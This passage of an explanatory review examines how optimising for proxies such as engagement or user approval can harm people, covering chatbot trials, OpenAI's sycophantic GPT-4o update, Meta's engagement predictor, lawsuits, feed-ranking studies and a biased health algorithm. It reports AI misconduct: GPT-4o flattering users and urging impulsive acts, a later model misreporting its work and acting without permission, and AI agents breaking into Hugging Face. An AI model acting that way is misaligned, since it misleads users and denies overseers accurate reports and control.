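Many people also talk to chatbots for company, so researchers have looked for effects on loneliness and mental health. Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, randomly assigned 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day either chatting with Replika, a companion app, or playing word games. After three weeks, the groups did not differ significantly in loneliness or social health, which includes feeling part of a community. The Replika users reported a stronger wish for company than the word-game group after one and two weeks,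 but not after three.

Replika users who saw the chatbot as more humanlike tended to believe that it had improved their relationships, but their social health scores did not support this belief. Only 155 people completed the study, about 78 per group, and a trial of that size can easily miss an effect smaller than about 0.45 standard deviations. The result makes a large average effect in either direction unlikely but does not rule out a small one.

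Kirk and colleagues ran a month-long trial in which 2,028 British adults used versions of a model ranging from cold to warm. The trial was big enough to detect much smaller effects. Users of the warm versions felt 6 points sadder on a 100-point scale when conversations ended, and became more interested in future AI companionship. They did not find these versions more helpful, and their emotional and social health was no different from that of people who used the cold versions.

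Moderately warm versions produced the strongest attachment, because the warmest put some people off. Kirk and colleagues estimate that the typical model released in 2025 was slightly less warm than the version that produced the most attachment, and that models were becoming warmer. A company that tuned its model for attachment would therefore have reason to make it warmer.

The researchers also looked for participants who came to want the AI more while liking it less, a pattern that resembles the early stages of dependence. About 23 percent showed it. The researchers estimate one additional case for every 23 people who used a warm version instead of a cold one, or one for every 11 if the warm version also discussed emotional topics instead of politics. The pattern is based on changes in ratings over four weeks and is not a diagnosis. Some of the increase in sadness appeared only in the final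 week, when participants were about to lose access.

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment by researchers from MIT and OpenAI. They had 981 people use ChatGPT daily for four weeks, by text or voice and on different kinds of topics. Participants' loneliness and time with other people both fell slightly overall, but the experiment had no comparison group that used no chatbot, so the time of year could explain both changes.

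People who chose to spend more time with ChatGPT ended up lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable than those who spent less, even after the researchers allowed for differences at the start. But the researchers did not randomly assign usage time, and someone whose relationship ended during the month might have become lonelier and used ChatGPT more as a result. They did randomly assign people to voice or text. For the same amount of use, people assigned to voice were slightly less lonely than those assigned to text, though this advantage faded with heavy use.

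### Surveys of people who already use AI companions

People who join a trial may differ from those who seek out an AI companion, so surveys of existing users usefully complement trials. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, surveyed 1,131 adult users of Character.AI, a service that offers chatbots with invented personalities. Those who used it mainly for companionship reported lower well-being than other users. But more intensive use overall was associated with higher well-being, so the amount of use alone is a poor indicator of how users are doing. People with fewer friends and relatives were also more likely to seek companionship from a chatbot, so loneliness may have led to the use rather than resulted from it.

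Surveying the same people twice can help show whether heavy chatbot use or low well-being came first. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Initial chatbot use did not directly predict later well-being. The two had a small indirect link, because heavier users tended to remain heavier users, and heavy users at the second survey had lower well-being. They also spent less time with other people in person, which accounted for most of the link.

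This is consistent with chatbots replacing human company, but does not prove it. The second survey measured chatbot use, time with others and well-being at the same time, so people who were already unhappy might have withdrawn from friends and turned to the chatbot. Nearly two thirds of the original participants did not answer the second survey, and those who did may not be typical.

Chatbots can also help their users. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) reports a randomised trial of a tool designed to support university students' well-being. Loneliness fell over the term in both groups, but it fell slightly more among students who had the tool, and their sense of belonging also rose slightly. A chatbot's purpose may therefore matter as much as how often people use it.

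### How large the harm is, and for whom

Several of these studies report differences in standard deviations, which makes their sizes roughly comparable.

| Study | Comparison | Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ibrahim and colleagues | Flattering or neutral AI, three weeks | Satisfaction with social interactions | −0.20 |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | Flattering or neutral AI, three weeks | Time with other people | −0.03 (not significant) |
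| Kirk and colleagues | Warm or cold AI, four weeks | Emotional health | 0.00 (not significant) |
| Kirk and colleagues | Warm or cold AI, four weeks | Social health | +0.04 (not significant) |
| Kirk and colleagues | Emotional or political topics, four weeks | Emotional health | −0.06 |
| Zhang and colleagues | More intensive use a year earlier | Well-being, by way of continued use | −0.03 |

The first five rows come from random assignment, so the significant differences among them probably reflect real effects of the AI. The last row is a correlation. By the usual convention, 0.2 counts as a small effect, and the others are much smaller. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, the plausible range for the effect on emotional health is −0.05 to +0.05, which is good evidence that four weeks of a warm manner make little difference to the average person. The trial doesn't rule out an effect that warm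 and cold versions share. The experiment that paid ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants compared use with non-use and found a small drop in loneliness.

The best-supported findings are that people prefer flattering advice and that it affects how they judge a conflict, at least when the alternative is criticism. This is a proxy failure if developers treat users' approval as a sign that the advice was good. Studies have not established harm to average well-being. The student trial ran for a term and the others for about a month at most, and effects could grow, fade or level off over years of use.

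It is also unclear who is most at risk. Ibrahim and colleagues found no sign that flattery had larger effects on people who were more agreeable or had weaker social ties, and Cheng and colleagues found similar effects across personalities and age groups. These results suggest that ordinary users are susceptible too, but they may not apply to people in a mental health crisis, because trials of the general population include few such people, if any. If a chatbot seriously harmed one user in 10,000, it would harm 10,000 people in a user base of 100 million, but a trial with 2,028 participants would have about an 80% chance of including no such case.

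## Deployed chatbots: a withdrawn update, an engagement predictor and lawsuits

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which then had about 500 million weekly users. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

OpenAI published two accounts of what happened. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* came out within days and attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) followed on 2 May and describes the training and pre-launch checks in more detail.

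### How the update became sycophantic

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once. These reflect whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the company's written principles for its models, and whether users like it. The model's behaviour depends on how much weight each signal gets.

The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. Such feedback is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. The update also changed how the model used memory and gave it fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

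An example with invented numbers shows how harmless-looking changes can add up. Say the primary signal gives a frank answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' thumbs give them 0.5 and 0.9. If a share *w* of the total weight goes to the thumbs, the combined scores are

frank answer = 0.8(1 − *w*) + 0.5*w*

flattering answer = 0.6(1 − *w*) + 0.9*w*

| Weight on users' thumbs (*w*) | Frank answer | Flattering answer |
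|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 12% | 0.76 | 0.64 |
| 24% | 0.73 | 0.67 |
| 36% | 0.69 | 0.71 |

If three changes each move 12 percentage points of weight from the primary signal to user approval, a team that tests them one at a time will find that the frank answer still scores well above the flattering one, but a model trained with all three will learn to flatter.

Williams and colleagues had already produced this kind of proxy failure in experiments with simulated users. OpenAI's case involved real users, and their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings were only one of several signals.

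OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. The most direct test would be to retrain the same model without the new signal and see whether the sycophancy disappeared, but neither account describes such an experiment. OpenAI had also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so in general.

### Why the checks before launch missed it

The update went through four kinds of check.

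| Check | What it covered | Result | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Maths, coding, chat and personality, on prepared sets of prompts | Generally good | No test tracked sycophancy |
| Expert testing | Staff talked to the model and judged how it behaved | Some felt that it was slightly off | They worried more about tone and style, and nobody explicitly named sycophancy |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus topics such as suicide and health | No problem reported | A flattering answer to an ordinary user fell outside their main focus |
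| A/B test | Thumbs, side-by-side preferences and usage among a small group of users | The users seemed to like it | It could not separate good answers from agreeable ones |

The A/B test was a poor check on this update because it relied partly on thumbs-up ratings, and training had already pushed the model towards answers that earn them. A sycophantic model should do well on such a test.

Only the expert testers gave any warning. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back an update with good scores because some of its staff had vague doubts about it. It chose to launch, and later called this "the wrong call". The decision may have looked more reasonable at the time than it does in hindsight, because testers may also have had doubts about earlier updates that turned out to be fine. OpenAI gives no figures on this, so the case doesn't show how often such warnings are right.

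The missing sycophancy test is harder to excuse. OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and its researchers were studying emotional reliance on chatbots, but this work had not yet produced a pre-launch test. A simple test could count how often a model sides with someone who is clearly in the wrong, as Cheng and colleagues later did with disputes from an online forum. A rise in that count could have served as a guardrail metric.

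OpenAI monitored users' feedback over the weekend after the update had reached everyone, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. That night the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation, to reduce the flattery quickly. On Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours. The fault was obvious enough for the company to notice within days, but a milder shift towards flattery might have stayed in the product much longer.

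One withdrawn update is a poor guide to how common the problem is. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since May 2024, all without a launch test for sycophancy, so others could have made the model somewhat more flattering without anyone finding out.

### What OpenAI promised and what it did later

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process. It also promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and poor personality as reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence was testers' impressions and the A/B results looked good. It planned to let some volunteers try updates early, and to announce even subtle changes along with their known limitations.

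OpenAI's promise to block launches addresses the decision that went wrong in April. In its first account, the company also promised to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction in training. This could help with advice that feels good at first and turns out badly a month later, but not with mistakes that users never discover.

In September 2026 OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because of the model's behaviour, Zeff (2026) reported in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*. The model was better than earlier ones at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help, but it did worse than its predecessor on alignment tests, which measure how well a model keeps to what people want from it. It was not always honest about what it had or hadn't done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes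 used outside tools when this might have been unsafe. OpenAI confirmed the decision, saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

In 2026, OpenAI put a concern about a model's behaviour ahead of its better abilities, whereas in 2025 it had put good metrics ahead of such a concern. The 2026 warning was easier to act on, because it came from test results rather than a feeling among staff. It also concerned deception and acting without permission, so OpenAI has yet to show publicly that it would hold back a model that users love for its flattery.

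The 2025 promises may not be the reason for the change. In its account of how it developed GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI connects its stricter alignment thresholds with a more recent incident, in which its AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The company paused some training for two weeks afterwards. OpenAI's safety overview for Astra describes alignment tests that can stop a model before the company's own staff use it. This goes further than the 2025 promise, which covered only launches.

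### Meta's system for predicting engagement

An A/B test to measure how a new version of Meta's AI assistant affects engagement takes seven days, and a company can run only a few A/B tests at once. *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions* (Li, Nath and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that predicts the result before any user sees the new version.

The researchers labelled each past conversation 1 if the user started a new session within six hours of the last one ending, and 0 otherwise. They then trained a language model, called the engagement classifier, to predict this label from the conversation and the assistant's answer. To compare a new version of the assistant with the current one, they had both answer the same 4,832 prompts from past conversations, scored every answer with the classifier, and compared the two versions' average scores.

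A difference in these scores is not yet a prediction about an A/B test, which measures engagement over seven days instead of return visits within six hours. The researchers therefore added a calibration step, based on earlier A/B tests:

predicted change in engagement = *d*(β₁*z*₁ + β₂*z*₂ + β₃*z*₃ + β₄*z*₄)

Each *z* is something Meta knows about the comparison beforehand, each β is the weight that best fitted the earlier tests, and *d* adjusts for how long the A/B test lasts. One *z* is the difference in classifier scores. Another records whether the new version uses a model from a higher, lower or equal capability tier. The paper does not disclose the weights or identify the other two *z* variables, although its supplement mentions measures of formatting and output length.

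In one batch of five experiments, 22 comparisons were between models of different tiers, and all 22 showed a clear change in engagement. Without calibration, the classifier predicted the wrong direction every time, while the calibrated system got all 22 right.

Altogether, the researchers had 489 comparisons from 27 experiments. Many of them overlapped with the data used to build the system, so the fairest test is the last batch, 113 comparisons from eight experiments that ran after the researchers had fixed the formula. The system predicted a clear change in 75 of these, and the A/B test confirmed 58. In the other 17 the A/B test found no clear change in either direction. The A/B tests found 68 clear changes in total, so the system missed ten. The paper sums this up with the F1 score, which penalises both false alarms and misses:

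precision = 58 ÷ 75 = 77.3%

recall = 58 ÷ 68 = 85.3%

F1 = 2 × 58 ÷ (75 + 68) = 81.1%

| Type of comparison | Number | F1, classifier alone | F1, calibrated system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models of different tiers | 35 | 3.0% | 97.1% |
| Models of the same tier | 78 | 63.0% | 66.7% |
| All | 113 | 34.3% | 81.1% |

Most of the improvement comes from comparisons between tiers, where knowing which model is more capable helps a great deal. Meta mainly uses the system for harder comparisons, between system prompts or between versions of a model saved at different points in its training, which usually belong to the same tier. Within a tier, the calibrated system scores 66.7 percent, and its lead over the classifier alone could be due to chance. Its average score per experiment is lower, at 63.0 percent, partly because three of the eight experiments contributed only one comparison each and it scored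 zero on two of those. The researchers made all their predictions in advance but chose how to analyse them after the results were in.

Even a perfect version of this system would predict only engagement. Li and colleagues write that "the optimization target is not user welfare", and that a system tuned to it can reward needlessly long interactions. For example, a conversation is labelled 0 if someone asks how to fill in a tax form, gets a correct answer and has no more questions that day, but 1 if they get a wrong answer and come back an hour later to complain. The label could also reward flattery, since participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments were more willing to return to a flattering model.

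The researchers therefore want people to use the predictions to decide what to test, and never as the basis for a launch. That limit is sensible, but the predictions can still influence which versions reach users. If a team writes 20 system prompts and has room to test three, choosing by predicted engagement eliminates 17 before any user has tried them, possibly including one that would have helped people finish sooner. The A/B test of the remaining three also measures engagement.

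Li and colleagues also note that a version that greatly helps a small group, such as speakers of a less common language, may hardly change average engagement, so a team could drop it without noticing that benefit. They recommend that a person look at the lowest-ranked versions before anyone rejects them. The study did not measure how users fared, so it is not evidence that Meta's assistant harms anyone.

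### The states' case against OpenAI

OpenAI describes the sycophancy of April 2025 as unintended, but eight American states allege that the company designed ChatGPT to be overly agreeable and to imitate compassion so that people would trust it and spend more time with it. According to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026), the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts on 14 October 2026. They also allege that ChatGPT has reinforced delusions, given dangerous medical advice and encouraged some users to harm themselves or others.

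The main legal charge is that OpenAI told the public its products were safe when they were not. The states cite sycophancy as evidence that the company manipulated users to increase engagement and make them dependent (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). The suits also accuse OpenAI of collecting children's data without proper consent, and warn of AI agents that commit computer crimes. The states want courts to order changes to ChatGPT and impose financial penalties.

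The states coordinated their eight lawsuits and used the same lawyers, and Bernard and Hendrix found long identical passages in the complaints. The lawsuits are therefore better read as one set of allegations that eight courts will consider than as eight separate investigations that reached the same conclusion.

OpenAI replied that "no system can be perfect" and that its protections for young people go beyond those of many other AI products (*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026). These protections include parental controls and reminders to take a break. In August 2026 the company had introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) notes that all the incidents in the suits may date from before that release. The states doubt that the current version is any safer, and Common Sense Media,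 a group that campaigns on children's use of media, found that some of the new protections did not work as intended.

No court appears to have ruled on the eight states' allegations by early December 2026. Florida had filed a similar suit in June, which a federal judge sent back to state court in September, according to Dickerson (2026), in *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*. That ruling leaves open whether Florida's claims are true. Texas has since sued, alleging that ChatGPT often gives harmful advice and is addictive to children, as Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims* reports. California followed in November, accusing OpenAI of deceptive claims about safety, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026).

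Much of the argument about sycophancy depends on what OpenAI knew. It was a proxy failure if the company raised engagement without realising that its models had begun to flatter people, but a trade-off at users' expense if managers knew and accepted the flattery because people would use ChatGPT more. OpenAI's own reports fit the first explanation better, since testers noticed something odd but did not identify it, although the company chose what to include in those reports. According to PPC Land, Florida's complaint quotes OpenAI's statement that GPT-4o had become overly supportive. That statement confirms how the model behaved but does not explain why the company allowed it.

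Internal documents could provide better evidence. *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing* (Harvey, 2026) reports that in June 2026 New York's attorney general, acting for 42 states, ordered OpenAI to hand over records on how it keeps users engaged and details of ChatGPT's sycophancy. OpenAI said it was cooperating. A memo in which staff predicted more return visits from a more flattering model would support the states' account, while records of staff trying to reduce flattery even though this reduced engagement would support OpenAI's.

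Dozens of private suits against the company raise a different problem, which is how to tell whether a chatbot harmed a particular person. ChatGPT has 500 million users a week, so many people will go through a crisis soon after talking to it even if it played no part. If one user in 100,000 would have had a crisis in a given week anyway, that makes 5,000 people. A record of the conversation can show that the chatbot encouraged someone to do something dangerous, which is a serious failure whatever happened next. To judge what the person would have done without that encouragement, a court also has to consider everything else it learns about the person's life.

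Counting such lawsuits also cannot establish how many people a chatbot has harmed, because some of the people in them would have come to harm anyway and others who were harmed never go to court. Estimating that number requires comparing the chatbot's users with similar people who used a different version or no chatbot. OpenAI's A/B test in April 2025 created two comparable groups by giving the update to some users and not others. Following up both groups would have been a reasonable way to look for harm, although a test with so few users could easily have missed rare harms.

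## Social media feeds and a health care algorithm

Outside researchers can rarely run a company's A/B tests, but they can approximate them on social media. Without the company's help, they can use a browser extension to record the posts a platform picks for a user, or to rearrange those posts before the user sees them.

### What Twitter's ranking amplified

In early 2023 Twitter, now called X, ordered tweets by how likely a user was to engage with them, for example by replying, retweeting or spending at least two minutes on them. Milli, Carroll and colleagues compared this ranking with showing the newest tweets first in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025). They recruited 806 American users in February 2023. For each person they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm chose, and the ten newest tweets from accounts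 the person followed. Participants read the two sets mixed together in random order. For each tweet they answered questions about its tone, how it made them feel, and whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

Comparing two feeds for the same person largely rules out the possibility that a feed is full of angry tweets only because the user likes angry accounts, since the newest-first feed already reflects whom the person follows. The differences below are in standard deviations, and all are statistically significant.

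| Outcome | Twitter's ranking compared with newest first |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in the tweet | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed, political tweets only | +0.75 |
| Partisanship of political tweets | +0.24 |
| Hostility to the side the reader opposes | +0.24 |
| Anger the reader felt | +0.27 |
| Happiness the reader felt | +0.12 |
| Reader's opinion of the opposing side | −0.17 |
| Reader wants tweets like this, all tweets | +0.06 |
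| Reader wants tweets like this, political tweets only | −0.18 |

The posts Twitter selected made readers both happier and angrier. The researchers had expected readers to feel happier but less angry, since people should return to a site that makes them feel good.

Twitter's A/B tests had found that people spend more time on the site with the ranked feed. The ranking therefore raised engagement while selecting political tweets that people wanted less. This is a proxy failure if Twitter took engagement as a sign of what its users value. Across all tweets, however, people slightly preferred the algorithm's choices, so engagement was a poor guide mainly for political tweets.

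Milli and colleagues then ranked the same tweets by what users said they wanted. Each tweet got 1 point if the user wanted to see more like it, 0 if the user was indifferent and −1 if not, and the new feed showed the ten highest-scoring tweets out of about twenty. Its tweets were less angry and less partisan than those in Twitter's feed, and readers felt happier. But nearly all of the drop in partisanship came from removing tweets by the side the reader opposed. The new feed contained fewer attacks on the reader's own side and about as many on the other. People who get the political posts they ask for may therefore see fewer posts from those who disagree with them.

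The researchers also tried a small change to the ranking. When two tweets had the same score, they favoured the one without hostility towards the other side, which cut the attacks without filling the feed with posts from the reader's own side. Both versions of the ranking chose from only about twenty tweets, half of them picked for engagement, so polite posts from political opponents may have been scarce. The participants were also younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general.

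A newer audit offers a possible reason for the mismatch. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, asked 715 American users in autumn 2024 how much they cared about each of 19 values, such as tradition or caring for others. An AI model then labelled the values expressed in posts from their feeds. Posts from accounts people followed matched their values moderately well, with an average correlation of 0.30. For the subset of these posts that X's algorithm promoted, the correlation was −0.15. The negative correlation was much stronger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and it disappeared for Republicans when the study was repeated.

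The researchers suspect replies. People mostly like and repost things they agree with, but they also reply in order to argue. A feed algorithm typically adds up its predictions, giving each kind of engagement a weight:

score = *w*₁ × chance of a like + *w*₂ × chance of a reply + …

Code that Twitter published in 2023 gave a reply up to 27 times the weight of a like. Suppose a user has a 10 percent chance of liking one post and a 0.1 percent chance of replying to it, but a 2 percent chance of liking another and a 1 percent chance of replying to it. With weights of 1 and 27, the first post scores 0.127 and the second 0.29, so the second ranks higher even though the user is five times less likely to like it. If the user then replies to argue with it, the algorithm learns to show more posts of that kind.

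This explanation is plausible but rests on little data. The researchers recorded 961 usable likes, reposts and replies. Replies made up 6.8 percent of engagement in the study, and if the same share holds for the usable records, about 65 of them were replies. The researchers did not test whether giving replies less weight would bring the feed closer to people's values.

### The case for ranking by engagement

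Platforms have good evidence that ranking by engagement brings people back. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) draws on public and leaked documents and on a private workshop with 18 participants, including staff from seven large platforms. When Facebook and Instagram gave some users a mostly chronological feed in 2020, the time they spent fell by 20 percent on Facebook and 10 percent on Instagram over three months. Users whom Twitter had kept on a chronological feed for years saw about 38 percent fewer tweets a day than other users.

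Jonathan Stray, a co-author of the paper, argued in an interview with Hendrix (2024), *Ranking Content On Signals Other Than User Engagement*, that engagement ranking is not universally bad for users, because people who return to a product for months or years are probably getting something out of it. This argument supports retention (whether people keep coming back) as a metric more than it supports time spent. But in Kleinberg and colleagues' model of inconsistent preferences, people keep visiting a feed even when its pull has cancelled most of their benefit, so users may still be losing a lot when retention is good.

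In the 2020 experiment, chronological feeds increased the share of content from untrustworthy sources by 70 percent on Facebook and 20 percent on Instagram. The platforms' ranked feeds also took post quality into account, for example by demoting clickbait, and the chronological feeds lost some of that protection.

Quality and engagement often conflict. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wrote in 2018 that people engage more with posts close to the limit of what Facebook allows, even when they later tell the company they dislike them. Several experiments suggest that a platform can give up some engagement now and gain retention later. When YouTube ranked "trashy" or tabloid-style videos lower, watch time was down 0.5 percent after three weeks, but after three months it was higher than among users without the change. At Facebook, users whose feeds lacked most of the quality measures were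 more active after a month but less active after two years. In both cases, the worse feed would have looked better in an A/B test of one or two weeks.

Platforms also survey users, asking questions such as whether a post was worth their time. Few users answer, so companies train a model to predict everyone else's answers, as they do with clicks. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop did this. One reported a correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers, so the predictions accounted for only about 4 percent of the variation. Several platforms said that at least one of their survey models was associated with better long-term retention, but Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence for this.

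Changes to a feed seldom have a measurable effect on well-being. The effects are typically below 0.05 standard deviations after one to six months, according to Cunningham and colleagues. A simple trial would need about 6,300 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of 0.05 standard deviations. After a major change to its ranking in 2018, Facebook surveyed 100,000 people and found no difference in general well-being between users who had the change and users who had gone without it for six months.

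Given these results, any one ranking change is unlikely to cause large harm on average. As with chatbots, though, an average can hide serious harm to a small group, such as people with eating disorders who see many diet videos. These experiments also change the feed for only some users, so they can miss the effects of changing it across the whole platform. For example, some publishers respond to a ranking change by changing what they post for everyone.

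Some of the paper's authors worked for LinkedIn or Pinterest, and outsiders can't check what participants said in the workshop. But several of the findings embarrass the platforms, and most of the figures above come from documents that others can read.

### Experiments that changed people's feeds

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested five alternatives to the way Facebook, Reddit and X rank posts. From September 2024 to February 2025, a browser extension altered participants' feeds on desktop computers. The analysis covers 9,386 people, each randomly assigned to one of the alternatives or to the ordinary feeds. One alternative promoted posts that showed curiosity, compassion or reasoning. Another did the same and also demoted insults and outrage. The others added news from reliable sources, or replaced political posts with ones that challenged stereotypes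 or that both Republicans and Democrats would probably find valuable.

Taken together, the five versions reduced hostility between supporters of the two parties by 0.03 standard deviations. The gap between how warmly people felt towards their own party and the other party narrowed by about 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 100. Daily use fell by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.2 minutes on Reddit but rose by 0.32 minutes on X. Well-being did not change, and people reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms.

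The drop in hostility is small, and the researchers tested ten main outcomes, so chance could explain it, though an earlier experiment makes that less likely. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) used a language model to move hostile political posts up or down in people's X feeds. According to Stray and colleagues, ten days of this changed the same measure by 2.1 points. Milli and colleagues note that moving such posts down did not reduce how much people liked and shared.

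Hiding toxic posts reduced engagement more than reordering posts did. Beknazar-Yuzbashev (2025), in *Essays on Economics of Media*, used a browser extension that hid toxic posts on Facebook, X and YouTube. Time on Facebook fell by about 10 percent, and users partly made up for it by visiting other sites. The evidence on their welfare was mixed. A platform may therefore be able to make a feed less hostile by reordering posts without losing much engagement, but face a trade-off if it hides toxic ones.

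A redesigned feed may even please users more. An experiment on Bluesky, a smaller network, compared engagement ranking with an algorithm that gives extreme users less prominence and better represents the whole conversation. According to Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling*, the redesigned feed contained less divisive content and users enjoyed the platform more. Northwestern University's *Engagement-based algorithms amplify outrage and toxic political content* (2026) is more cautious, saying the redesign did not hurt users' overall experience. It adds that a newest-first feed also exposed users to less contentious content.

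In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) examined what happens when people start using X's ranked feed. In summer 2023 they paid 4,965 American users to spend about seven weeks on either the ranked feed or the chronological one. About a quarter had been using the chronological feed beforehand. When these users switched to the ranked feed, their engagement rose by 0.14 standard deviations and their views on policy and current events became more conservative by 0.12 standard deviations. People who switched from the ranked feed to the chronological one showed no significant change in either measure.

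The likely reason is that the ranked feed introduced people to conservative activists, whom they followed and would keep seeing in a chronological feed. If so, experiments that turn ranking off can miss effects that began when users first turned it on. The algorithm would also have influenced the newest-first feed in Milli and colleagues' audit, because its earlier recommendations affected whom people followed. However, people who had chosen the chronological feed may simply react differently from others.

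Neither switch significantly affected well-being. But only about 1,200 participants had started on the chronological feed, and the estimate for them is compatible with a fall in well-being of up to about 0.1 standard deviations.

### Meta's settlement with the states

In August 2026 four states took Meta to trial in Oakland, California, over alleged harms to children from Instagram and Facebook. Less than ten days later, on 26 August, Meta settled with 52 attorneys general, who represented states, US territories and Washington, D.C. The company will pay as much as $17.1 billion to resolve allegations that its platforms are addictive and put children in danger (News From The States, *Meta to pay 47 states up to $17.1B*, 2026). Meta denied the allegations and admitted no wrongdoing (Bansal and Hendrix, *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*, 2026).

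About $12 billion of the money is guaranteed. The rest depends on whether Meta's competitors accept similar restrictions and payments. Meta puts the total at about $18 billion, probably because it includes a separate agreement with Texas. The American Enterprise Institute's *Meta's Multistate Settlement over Alleged Harm to Minors and Deception* (2026) counts that agreement in the same total.

Meta's *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026) sets out what will change for users under 18 in the participating states. They get two hours a day across Instagram and Facebook, and can turn this limit off only with a parent's permission. By default, the apps block them from midnight to 6 am, mute most notifications during school hours and hide the number of likes. The apps show a prompt after every 15 minutes of continuous use. Direct messages are exempt from the time limits. Most of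 the terms last for ten years.

The time limits cap the metric, which protects teenagers to some extent even if nobody corrects the ranking. Teenagers may choose a feed without personalised recommendations or turn off autoplay, and parents may require either, but neither is the default. Cunningham and colleagues quote an internal Meta document on how much defaults matter. When people had to choose to hide like counts, 0.72 percent did so, but when the counts were hidden by default, 35 percent left them hidden. Meta will remind teenagers that the non-personalised feed exists, which may help, but most will probably keep the default.

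Jennifer King, who studies privacy and data policy at Stanford University, criticised the settlement for leaving infinite scroll unchanged, the design in which a feed never ends. Meetali Jain, who runs the advocacy organisation Tech Justice Law, objected that it relies too much on parents and does not address default algorithms designed to keep children on the platforms. Meta argues that restricting one app sends teenagers to another, and has called on TikTok and YouTube to adopt the same rules. Beknazar-Yuzbashev's finding that users partly moved to other sites gives this argument some support, though his experiment hid toxic posts from adults and set no time limits.

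An independent auditor, chosen jointly by Meta and a committee of up to six attorneys general's offices, will check whether Meta keeps its promises. The auditor can interview staff, inspect systems, read raw data and internal documents, and take concerns straight to the committee. If the auditor finds a material weakness, Meta must draw up a plan to correct it, but the auditor's other recommendations are not binding. Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a non-profit, pointed out that the states apparently have to keep the audit reports confidential, so parents may be unable to judge the results for themselves.

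The settlement does not establish that Instagram or Facebook caused harm to children. A company may settle because it expects to lose, or to avoid the cost and risk of a long trial even if it expects to win. The jury never reached a verdict. Individuals and school districts still have claims against Meta, so another court may decide the question.

### A health care algorithm that predicted cost

A well-known case from 2019 involved a commercial algorithm used in American health care. Hospitals and insurers run programmes that give extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments, to people with complex health needs. Places are limited, so many organisations used the algorithm to find the patients who needed them most. Unlike social media users, these patients had no settings to change, and most probably did not know that an algorithm had scored them. The algorithm was intended to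 help the sickest patients, but it scored them by how much they were expected to cost over the following year.

Cost seems a reasonable proxy for health needs because sick people generally need more care, but it can understate the needs of Black patients in the United States, who often receive less care than equally ill white patients. The reasons include poverty, poor access and distrust of doctors. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large teaching hospital. Among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, care for Black patients cost about $1,800 less a year. The algorithm did not use race as an input, but because it predicted cost about equally well for both groups, it gave Black patients lower scores than equally sick white patients.

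The hospital automatically selected patients with scores in the top 3 percent for its programme. At that threshold, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Blood tests and blood pressure readings also showed that Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score, so the gap did not come only from how doctors recorded diagnoses.

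The researchers simulated a fairer selection to estimate how many Black patients the algorithm had passed over. They replaced the healthiest white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until Black and white patients at the threshold were equally ill. This raised the share of Black patients in the selected group from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

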